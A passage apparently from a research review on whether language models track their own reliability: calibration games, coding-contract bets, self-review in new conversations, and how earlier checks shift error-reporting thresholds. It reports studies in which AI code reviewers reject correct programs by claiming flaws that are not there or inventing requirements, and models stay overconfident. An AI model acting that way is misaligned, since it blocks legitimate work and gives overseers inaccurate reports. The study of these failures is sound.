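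A model may also recognise that inserted text isn't its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained beyond simple text prediction recognise and react to text they have generated. Researchers can't reliably test this by asking a model whether someone has altered its answer, because models are biased towards saying yes, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes. That benchmark instead checks whether models mention the change without being asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with the bias by including unaltered conversations and averaging the accuracy on altered and unaltered ones, so that a model that always says yes scores only 50%.

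Inserted errors work well for testing whether wrong text harms an ability the model already has, which is how Nam and colleagues used them. They are a poor substitute for real errors for testing whether a model learns where it is unreliable, because they don't show where it actually fails.

A better experiment would show the model's real errors in the model's own turn, in the user's message, and in a new conversation. It would also include other models' wrong answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of ownership from that of question difficulty. Finally, it would need to show correct answers in the same places, to test whether the model had become better at finding errors or just more suspicious.

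### Reviewing work in a new conversation

If a model judges its work less well in the conversation that produced it, the obvious remedy is to have it review the work in a new one. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five inserted errors, such as code that treated Saturdays as working days. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

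The table gives the F1 score for finding the inserted errors.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, with only the work | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, first review | 27.1% |
| New conversation, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically robust. Reviewing in a new conversation was better than a second review in the original one, but not clearly better than a single review there. It ranked first in only one of the three runs.

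Song originally reported a broader advantage. While checking the records for a new version of the paper, Song excluded one run of the first review in the original conversation because it might not contain the model's unedited output. With that run included, the new conversation is significantly better than all three alternatives.

Even the remaining result may not be due to the new conversation alone. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original conversation but in English in the new one. The language may have affected both the quality of the reviews and the automatic scoring, which compared the reported errors with descriptions in Korean. The errors had also been inserted into the work, so the model wasn't reviewing its own mistakes in any of the four conditions.

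A new conversation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The models that Jin and colleagues tested always judged answers in a new conversation, yet they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. In a separate test, the models could check and revise their answers over five rounds, but they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set.

A more specific question helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differed, they asked a new copy of the model about the visual detail that would decide between them, without showing it either answer. This check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

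## Whether a record of failures improves confidence estimates

A model that can't find the mistake in a particular answer can still learn how often it is wrong. If it has failed four of its last eight coding jobs, it should lower its estimated chance of succeeding at the ninth, even if it can't identify why it failed.

### Nine coding contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested this with their series of nine programming jobs, each with a dollar to win or lose. Before each job, the model could see its earlier code and results. It estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the job.

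The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once, so every task had an even chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. A model could learn from its record only how often it fails or what kind of task it fails.

The table compares two models with a perfect forecaster, which would always know whether it could do the job.

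| Measure | Perfect forecaster | GPT-4.1, over nine contracts | Claude Sonnet 3.5, over nine contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 50% | Far too high, almost no change | Fell somewhat, still too high |
| Contracts accepted | 50% | Almost no change | Fell to about 50% by the fifth |
| AUROC | 1 | Rose slightly | Did not improve |
| Average profit per contract | $0.50 | Stayed near zero | Rose |

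The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, mainly because they had become more selective. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee that a model learns from its record. AUROC rose a little in most models and fell in several smaller ones. Every model remained overconfident on the ninth contract.

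### Higher profit without better discrimination

If a model's true chance of success is $p$, its expected profit from accepting a contract is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1.$$

If a model estimates its chance of success at 90%, its expected earnings from a contract are 80 cents by that estimate. If its real chance is 50%, its expected earnings are zero. Accepting every contract in this experiment therefore earns nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

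A model can earn more just by becoming stricter. Suppose it is offered 200 jobs, of which it can complete 100, and it earns $1 for each job it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. At first it accepts 97 of the jobs it can do and 88 of those it can't, for a profit of $9. Later it accepts 64 and 36, for a profit of $28. Its profit has roughly tripled, but its sensitivity, $d'$, is about 0.7 in both cases. It has only raised the confidence it requires to accept a job, or lowered its confidence in every job.

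In the experiment, the share of jobs the models accepted fell much more than their predicted chance of success. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, because all the models accepted jobs only when they estimated a better than even chance of success. If a model requires an 80% chance and most of its estimates are around 85%, lowering those estimates by ten points will make it decline most jobs. The models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, so the main problem was that those probabilities were too high.

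Calling this risk aversion assumes that the models treated their own estimates as accurate. A model that requires 80% confidence might be risk-averse, or it might treat its own "80%" as a lower probability. In the second case, its decisions would reflect more self-knowledge than its stated confidence does.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing failures. Barkan and colleagues told every model that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful. Some models may have been following that advice, although GPT-4.1 received it too and hardly changed. The results also average over histories with many failures and histories with few, and there was no control conversation of equal length. The models learned nothing about the jobs they declined, so the most selective ones had the least evidence to learn from.

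### A game that scores confidence

In *Credence Calibration Game?*, Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) gave models feedback on both their answers and their confidence. Each model first played a game in which it answered questions with two options and chose a confidence between 50% and 99%. The higher its confidence, the more points it gained for a right answer or lost for a wrong one. After each round, they also told it whether it had been overconfident or underconfident so far. The model then answered new questions with the record of the game in its prompt.

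The researchers tried two scoring rules. Under the harsher rule, a right answer at 99% confidence earned 99 points and a wrong one lost 564, so the best strategy was to report one's true confidence. Under the symmetric rule, a wrong answer lost only as many points as a right one would have earned, which rewards exaggeration. A player who is 70% sure can expect about 20 points for saying 70% and about 40 for saying 99%.

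Yet the models became better calibrated under both rules, in all eight combinations of model and question set, so they can't have been adjusting their confidence just to maximise their score. They more likely responded to the plain statement that they were overconfident.

In the first version of the study, the harsher rule lowered ECE from 0.43 to 0.35 on average, while AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. A later version, renamed *REHEARSE*, separated the effect of the record from the effect of asking the model to reason step by step. The table shows averages over four models and three question sets.

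| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Record and reasoning | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The record lowered ECE by about 0.03 whether or not the model reasoned step by step. Reasoning lowered ECE far more, largely because the models got more answers right. The record raised AUROC slightly when added to the plain question and lowered it slightly when added to reasoning.

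The average also combines opposite effects in different models. When the models were not asked to reason step by step, the record raised AUROC on all three question sets for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, from an average of 0.56 to 0.63. It lowered AUROC on all three for the reasoning models o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, from an average of 0.72 to 0.69. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs. Llama and Gemma started close to chance, so they had more room to improve. Reading a record with varied confidence values may also have led them to use more of the scale, which would produce fewer tied confidence values.

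ECE, by contrast, fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on school arithmetic, where it was already well calibrated and its ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.049. The later version's game used questions about common misconceptions, which are chosen to make models overconfident. In one sample record, Llama was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. A model that learns to be less confident from such questions may also become less confident on easy arithmetic, where its answers are nearly always right.

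Longer records didn't reliably help. Fang and colleagues compared records of 10, 25, 50 and 100 rounds for two models on two question sets, with the models reasoning step by step. Ten rounds gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in three of the four cases. People trained with calibration graphs also made nearly all their progress right after the first round of feedback, which suggests that both the people and the models were learning something simple about their overall level of confidence.

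### Summaries and full transcripts

The game record lists each answer, the model's confidence in it and the correct option, but leaves out the questions. The model can learn from this record that it is overconfident, but not that it tends to fail at chemistry, for example. A full transcript, like the one in the contract experiment, would also let the model find subjects where it tends to fail, but it would have to tally the results itself.

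No study here gives the same model both kinds of record and then measures its confidence in new answers. The closest comparison is *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models answered multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects, in sessions of 50. A simulated user commented on the answers, but sometimes criticised right answers, accepted wrong ones or gave no clear verdict. Each model then estimated its accuracy in each subject, either with no history or after reading the questions and the user's comments.

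All 18 models perfectly repeated the correct accuracy figures when the researchers supplied them, but estimating accuracy from the history was much harder. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Gap with no history | Gap after reading the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 14 | 16 |
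| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 26 | 29 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 10 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 68 | 59 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 33 | 27 |

Fifteen of the 18 models made less accurate estimates after reading the history than without it. The unreliable comments seem to be the main reason. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues gave three models histories in which every answer had a correct label. GPT-5.5's average gap was then about 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was less than 1, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was still off by 16 or 17 points.

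When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, the gap between GPT-5.5's estimated and actual accuracy grew to 28 or 29 points. With that many false labels, a model that is right 93% of the time would appear to be right only about 67% of the time, a gap of 26 points. GPT-5.5 therefore did about as badly as if it had believed every label. A strong model can work out its score from an accurate transcript, but false labels from an unreliable critic can badly distort its estimate.

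Differences between subjects are harder to learn than an overall score, because a session of 50 questions spread over 20 subjects has only two or three questions per subject. Any learner would have trouble working out from so short a record which subjects it is unreliable in. Yin and colleagues also applied several statistical methods to the users' comments. For 14 of the 18 models, assigning every subject the same average worked better than estimating each subject separately.

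A record of failures can also worsen the estimates of a model that already underestimates its accuracy. With no history, 11 of the 18 models underestimated their accuracy on average, including GPT-5.5 by 6 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by more than 22. Every model was overconfident in the contract experiment, but those estimates were about specific coding tasks, half of which were beyond the models. A model can underestimate its accuracy on a whole subject and still be too sure of a particular answer. Showing it more of its failures might then make its confidence in particular answers more accurate but its estimate for the whole subject less accurate.

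A model can also have its past score available without using it in its predictions. In the contract experiment, models had access to a record showing that they had failed about half the jobs they had accepted, but they still predicted success more than half the time. *LADDER* measures how well a model describes its past performance, and Yin and colleagues warn that an accurate description doesn't necessarily predict later results.

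### Feedback that weakens discrimination

Corrective feedback can make a model's confidence less informative. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could remember who had produced a word. For some word pairs, the model read both words and repeated the second, and for others it supplied the second word itself. It later judged whether each second word had come from the user or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In half the conditions, it was told after each answer whether it was right.

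Without feedback, the models were biased towards attributing words to the user. They identified 76% of the user's words correctly but only 38% of their own. With feedback, both figures were about 57%, so the bias nearly disappeared on average but overall accuracy hardly changed. One model, Gemma 3 12B, began to swap the two answers systematically, much as the models in the corrective-labelling experiment learned to switch labels.

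Feedback also lowered the models' confidence and weakened the link between confidence and correctness, known as discrimination. Ranjan and colleagues could calculate discrimination for fewer than half of the possible cases, because in the rest a model had given every answer the same confidence, or had got them all right or all wrong. The longer conversations that feedback produced could have contributed to these effects. Remembering who wrote a word is also quite different from judging an answer about chemistry.

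These results partly match those for people, whose overall confidence or response bias changes more easily with feedback than their discrimination improves. Fang and colleagues' results fit this pattern best, because ECE fell almost everywhere while AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others. The contract experiment fits too, but it gave models only the outcomes of their work. That kind of feedback had very little effect on human football forecasters, so the improvement in some Claude models is larger than expected from the human results.

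The models resemble people less closely in two respects. Their overall adjustment was often small, even though they could see every past result. One round of confidence feedback cut the overconfidence of Stone and Opel's art students on hard slides by more than 40%, while the game record alone lowered models' ECE by only a tenth. This comparison is rough because the measures differ. Feedback also sometimes worsened the models' discrimination, whereas it usually left people's unchanged.

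### Confidence during a long task

A model working on a long task produces its own record. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and allowed up to 70 actions on each, such as running a command or editing a file. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. It could see its failed commands and abandoned attempts, but nobody told it whether its solution was right.

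They expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on problems they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on problems they would fail. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they had to reflect on the finished solution.

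Only four of the ten models were clearly better at separating successes from failures in their final estimates than in their first. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The Sonnet models became more cautious when told which jobs they had failed, but more confident when they had only their own unfinished work to judge from.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined models' confidence around the point where a solution first goes wrong. Four small open models worked through mathematics problems, and after each step stated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each faulty solution, using the correct solution as a guide. When tested on 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it picked exactly the right step in 85.

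Across 2,017 solutions with errors, average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence dropped by ten percentage points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and fewer than 2% of the other three models' errors. Later steps are more likely to come at or after an error, so Theron compared only steps at the same position. Confidence in the solution so far then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 for distinguishing sound steps from steps at or after an error.

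### Responding to doubt

Theron next replaced the model's confidence rating at the first error with 95% or 10% and let the model continue. The 10% rating did not indicate what the error was. Theron also inserted the same ratings into solutions that were correct so far, to measure how much false doubt reduced accuracy. The table shows the share of solutions that ended with the right answer.

| Model | After an error, rated 95% | After an error, rated 10% | After correct steps, rated 95% | After correct steps, rated 10% |
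|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low rating raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points, so the models could act on doubt they had not expressed on their own. Phi-4's figures are based on only 25 problems. Because the rating appeared in the model's own turn, in the same format as its other ratings, the models were not just deferring to a critical user.

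But the models also acted on doubt when their solutions were correct. When Llama was also told to recheck its work whenever confidence in the solution fell below 50%, the low rating raised its correction rate from 16.6% to 32.5% but cut the share of correct solutions it kept from 76.2% to 53.4%. Good self-monitoring requires a model to doubt its wrong solutions more than its correct ones, but a record of past failures mostly makes it more doubtful overall.

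Even when Theron inserted a sentence saying that the step probably contained an error, the models reached the right answer in only 13% to 43% of cases. They had trouble repairing mistakes as well as noticing them. The experiment doesn't show whether the models detected the error internally without expressing it in the rating. It also didn't include large models or models trained to reason at length, which may do better.

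Whether inserting doubt helps overall depends on how often it is justified. If a low rating raises the success rate by $g$ points after an error and lowers it by $l$ points after correct steps, the share of warnings that must be right for the gains to outweigh the losses is

$$\frac{l}{g + l}.$$

For Llama without the extra instruction, this is $13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0)$, or 56%. Llama's confidence dropped by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of comparable correct steps. If one step in five contained a first error, only about 35% of these drops would occur at an error, so a program that inserted a 10% rating at every such drop would probably lose more right answers than it gained.

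## Whether models get better at finding errors or only change how readily they report them

The doubt that Theron inserted helped models repair faulty solutions but also made them abandon correct ones. A similar trade-off arises when a model checks finished work. If it reports fewer errors after dealing with earlier ones, it may have become better at judging what counts as an error, or it may only have become less ready to report one.

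### Checking one solution before another

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether checking and repairing one mathematical solution changes how a model checks the next. The conversation has three steps:

1. The model reads a problem with a step-by-step solution. It reports whether the solution contains an error and, if so, where the first one is.
2. The user asks for a corrected solution, and the model writes one even if it found nothing wrong.
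3. The user presents an unrelated problem and solution, and the model checks that.

The request in the third step is identical, character for character, in every condition, and only the text before it changes. The baseline condition has no earlier exchange. In the filler condition, the model restates a problem in its own words without solving it, and the researchers match the length of each restatement to the episode it replaces. The filler does not mention errors, checking or repair.

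The solutions came from ProcessBench, a collection where people have marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there is none. The main test used 465 correct solutions, so any reported error was a false alarm. A separate set of 929 faulty solutions showed how many real errors the model caught. The model checked each solution eight times, because a small change in its readiness to report errors might not appear in a single answer. The researchers also repeated everything with five wordings of the request, such as "Audit the solution now" and "Give your audit".

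The study tested three open models with extended reasoning switched off. Each model produced its own 50 episodes, so the earlier check and repair were its own work, but the solution it had checked was not.

### Fewer false alarms without clearly better judgement

In all 15 combinations of model and wording, false alarms were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower after the episode than with the filler. The table shows the results for the main wording, except in the fourth row.

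| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms with no earlier exchange | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Change caused by the filler | +1.6 points | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Episode compared with filler | −4.0 points | −3.6 | −8.8 |
| The same, across five wordings | −2.8 to −4.0 | −3.6 to −6.4 | −6.3 to −11.5 |
| Real errors caught, before and after the episode | 90.8% → 90.5% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 96.9% → 95.7% |

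The models also caught slightly fewer real errors, which suggests that they had become less ready to report them. The signal detection measures support this, since the rates on Ministral imply that the criterion $c$ rose from −1.18 to −1.02 while the sensitivity $d'$ barely changed (1.37 to 1.40).

The threshold moved towards reporting fewer errors in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple comparisons, 13 of these shifts remained significant, but no change in $d'$ did. The models may still have become slightly better at finding errors, because the estimated change in $d'$ was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations and the test for $d'$ is only half as precise as the test for the threshold, but the evidence for a shift in the threshold is much stronger. Both changes are measured relative to having no earlier exchange, not relative to the filler.

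Thresholds also move for reasons unrelated to experience, because they depend on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was written by AI. Changing the order of the answer options moved the threshold, $c$, by 0.78 on average, in one direction or the other, but moved sensitivity, $d'$, by only 0.16.

### When the earlier check found an error

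The solutions in the ordinary episodes were correct, and the two Qwen models approved 86% to 88% of them. The models may have been lenient afterwards only because they were repeating the verdict "correct". To test this, Mazaheri and Mazaheri built a second set of episodes from solutions that contained an error. A model that tends to repeat its last verdict should raise more false alarms after reporting an error.

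Ministral's false-alarm rate was lower after episodes with faulty solutions than after ordinary ones. The difference was 5.6 points with the main wording and ranged from 4.1 to 5.9 points across the five wordings. For every wording, it remained statistically significant after correction.

In its ordinary episodes, Ministral wrongly reported an error in 33 of the 50 correct solutions, so its own earlier turn in those conversations contained a real, uncorrected mistake. After these episodes, its false-alarm rate was 10.3 points lower than with no earlier exchange. After the other 17, it was 0.8 points higher, which could be chance. A model that repeats the mistakes it sees should have raised more false alarms after reading one of its own. But the researchers didn't choose which episodes would contain a false alarm, and solutions that lead to one may differ in other ways.

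The model also received no feedback on whether its earlier verdict was right. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves after finding fault with work, not how it behaves after learning that it judged the work badly. A direct test would tell the model, after a false alarm, that the solution had been correct.

The effect of having reported an error is clear only in Ministral. The test hardly worked on Qwen3.6-27B, because 37 of the 50 supposed repairs still ended with a statement that the solution was correct. With the main wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B became 3.8 points more lenient after faulty solutions, but the effect was not reliable with the other four wordings.

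The repair itself also mattered in some models. In another version of the episodes with faulty solutions, the model restated its verdict instead of repairing the solution. Both Qwen models raised fewer false alarms with the repair than with the restatement, and the difference was reliable at four of the five wordings. Ministral showed no clear difference at any wording. The same overall shift may therefore have different causes in different models.

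### Which checkers this applies to

Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose their three models by testing whether instructions to be lenient or strict changed how often a model raised false alarms. They left two Gemma models out of the main analysis because the instructions hardly affected them. One of these, Gemma-4-31B, raised 1.6 points more false alarms after the episode than after the filler, the reverse of the main result. The finding therefore applies to models whose threshold for reporting errors changes with wording, and it has exceptions even among open models.

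On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the episode lowered false alarms more than a test prompt that discouraged them, so its effect was not just a milder form of obeying instructions. The prompt warned that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for false alarms than for missed errors. This warning lowered false alarms by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, while the episode lowered them by 3.6 points compared with the filler.

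Reasoning made the two Qwen models much better at checking for errors, and their false-alarm rates without an earlier exchange fell to about 6%. The episode still lowered those rates by 1.1 to 1.3 points compared with the filler, about the same proportional drop as before. The threshold for reporting an error moved again, but the small gains in $d'$ disappeared.

The researchers also varied whether the episode appeared in the model's turn or the user's, and whether a label attributed it to that model or another. The Qwen models' false-alarm rates differed by less than a percentage point across the four versions. Ministral raised more false alarms when the episode was in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it. The two results are compatible because those models were rating the code they had written,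 while Ministral was checking an unrelated solution.

### Do earlier verdicts pull later ones with them?

Mazaheri and Mazaheri contrast their result with earlier research in which 12 models gave yes-or-no judgements after reading a series of judgements on other items. As they summarise it, the models' judgements drifted towards the prevailing verdict, and a negative history had about one and a half times the effect of a positive one. Five earlier judgements had as much effect as fifty. The average shift was small (0.17 standard deviations) but larger for items on which the model was already unsure. On this account, a model that has just reported errors should report more.

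The evidence for that direction is weaker than the summary suggests. The same research measured token probabilities in two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, while they judged whether code was ready for use. Both became more likely to answer "yes" after a series of approvals, as expected, but also after a series of rejections. At least in this test, rejections made the models more lenient, as the reported error did with Ministral.

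The decision recorded for a past case and the facts of that case can also have opposite effects on a model's next decision. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models decide borderline requests, such as refund claims, with three similar past cases in the context, and changed either the decisions recorded for those cases or their facts. The table shows how each change affected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate for the new requests.

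| Change to the past cases | Near-copies of the new request | Cases resembling a different request |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | +42.7 points | +9.0 points |
| Facts that support approval instead of denial, no decisions shown | −29.0 points | −22.3 points |

Recorded approvals made approval more likely, but strong past cases made it less likely, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison. When the past cases resembled a different request, the recorded decisions had a much smaller effect, possibly none, but the facts of those cases still had an effect.

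This might explain Ministral's behaviour. Its earlier episode concerned an unrelated problem, so the verdict may have had little influence on the next one, while a badly flawed solution may have made the next solution look sound by comparison. But comparison can't be the whole explanation, because it should also make a solution look worse after a correct one, and the Qwen models became more lenient after checking correct solutions too.

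Yao and colleagues also had DeepSeek decide three clear cases itself before the borderline one, a setup closer to Mazaheri and Mazaheri's. DeepSeek approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. The direction again suggests a contrast effect between cases, but the difference could be due to chance.

Earlier verdicts are more dangerous when they concern the item under review. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) added information to the prompt, including a wrong earlier label for the same item. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of judgements that matched the wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The added information changed the prompt in other ways too, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

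The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. A list of verdicts gives the model an answer to copy, while a full episode also includes the work being judged, which the model can compare with the next piece, and sometimes a correction. Ministral's results rule out the simple explanation that a model repeats its last verdict, but verdicts may still influence later judgements in other models or on closely related items.

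### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a large shift in the opposite direction. They gave five models a correct program and a faulty one for each of more than 700 programming tasks, and asked whether each program met the task's requirements. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

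The table compares the shortest and fullest prompts on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. The $d'$ values are calculated from the two error rates. GPT-4o has no $d'$ value because it accepted no faulty programs with the fullest prompt, which would make $d'$ infinite.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
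| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 2.6 → 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 1.9 → 1.7 |

All five models rejected more programs, both correct and faulty, so most of the change was in their threshold for rejecting a program. Gemini's ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones hardly changed, and Llama's and Mistral's fell slightly. Claude's apparent improvement depends on accepting three fewer faulty programs.

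Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. It raised GPT-4o's wrongful rejection rate to 58.5%, but slightly lowered Gemini's and Mistral's. Mistral also accepted more than twice as many faulty programs with this prompt, so asking for more detail doesn't always make a model stricter.

The models gave their verdict before the explanation and the fix, so writing out a program's supposed faults couldn't have led them to reject it. The request must have changed the verdict, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. In nearly half of their explanations for rejecting correct programs, the models claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, they invented a requirement.

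These results are compatible with Mazaheri and Mazaheri's, because being asked to repair the current work differs from having already repaired something else. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested both situations. In one condition with no earlier episode, they told the model that it would have to repair the solution immediately if it reported an error. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was then about three points higher than when it had to produce a corrected solution whatever its verdict. If the model had been avoiding work, the rate would have been lower. The model therefore became stricter when its verdict determined whether it had to make a repair, and more lenient after it had completed one.

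A description of how someone did the work can also make a checker stricter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, with increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had checked them. The models caught almost every planted error at every level of detail, because the evidence was always visible. But false alarms rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while two Claude Opus models barely changed. Stronger models may have steadier thresholds for reporting errors, but a test in which models catch nearly every error can't show whether they got better at telling errors from correct work.

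### What a moved threshold costs

Leniency probably helped in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's main experiment. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms from the condition with no earlier exchange and judged 41 of them (82%) to be plainly wrong. Eight were defensible by a stricter standard, and one pointed to a possible mistake in the ProcessBench labels. In one plainly wrong report, Ministral confirmed that 5 trees × 6 lemons × 10 years = 300 but still flagged the step for its handling of units.

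Arithmetic and algebra complaints made up 97% of the drop in Ministral's false alarms, and none of the 21 such complaints sampled was defensible. Most of the reports the model stopped making therefore had no value. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of correct solutions passed, rose in all 15 combinations, but only six of the increases remained significant after correction. It did not clearly rise when the Qwen models reasoned before answering, because they had fewer false alarms to eliminate.

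Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two error rates, but a user may not. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the work is faulty, and the shift lowers the hit rate by $\Delta H$ and the false-alarm rate by $\Delta F$. The shift does more harm than good if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed error}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta H}.$$

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, $\Delta F$ was 3.5 points and $\Delta H$ was 1.6. If 100 of 1,000 solutions are faulty, the model raises about 31.5 fewer false alarms after the episode and misses 1.6 more errors. The shift is therefore harmful if a missed error is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

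Suppose each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, so the shift saves about $158 on false alarms. If a missed error costs $50, the extra misses cost $80 and the shift is worthwhile. If a missed error costs $500, perhaps because it ends up in a bridge design, the extra misses cost $800 and the shift loses more than $600 overall.

The share of faulty work matters as much as the costs. If half of the 1,000 solutions are faulty, the model misses eight more errors and raises only 17.5 fewer false alarms, so the shift is harmful even when a missed error costs $50. A team that measured only the share of the model's reports that were justified could overlook this, because that figure doesn't include the errors the model no longer reports.

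A stricter threshold can also make a model reject many more correct programs. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks used by Jin and Chen, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs when asked only for a verdict, and almost none with the fullest prompt. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, an increase of at least 14 for each faulty program it stopped accepting. Half of the programs in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were, that ratio would be nine times as high.

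A false alarm can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one if another program acts on it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model revised its answers according to a judge's reports. When the judge was not given the requirements, the revisions did not improve results on any of three datasets, and they broke more answers than they fixed. When the judge was given the requirements, results improved by 6 to 16 points with Claude Haiku as the judge, but got worse on school arithmetic with Gemini.

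Giving the checker new evidence can help it make fewer errors of one kind without making many more of the other. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests, and overturned the model's rejection if the fix proved unnecessary or made the program worse. In a new run on HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's wrongful rejections from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Much of the evidence came from the benchmark's own tests, so a developer without a good set of tests would probably see a smaller gain.

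## How the style of answers changes after mistakes

A model that has seen its mistakes may sound different even if its judgement has not improved. It may hedge more, apologise, write longer answers with visible checks, or imitate its earlier wording. Users notice these changes because few see a confidence score. There is little direct evidence, because most studies look at ordinary answers or at objections that researchers raised whether or not the answer was wrong.

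### Hedging and calibration

Hedging, or expressing doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "this might be", helps a user only if it appears mainly in wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and hedges in 10. If it hedges in 20 after being shown its mistakes, the extra hedges help only if they appear mainly in the 40 wrong answers.

| | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
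|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before confrontation | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Hedges double on right and wrong answers alike | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 40% | 40% |
| The same 20 hedges, better aimed | 4 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 80% | 30% |

In the second row, the model hedges more often, which could be mistaken for progress, but its hedged answers are no more likely to be wrong than its unhedged ones. Its tone may now match its overall accuracy better, but users still can't tell which answers to trust.

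The hedges that models produce unprompted give some information about whether an answer is wrong, but not much. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions and marked these hedges in the answers. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

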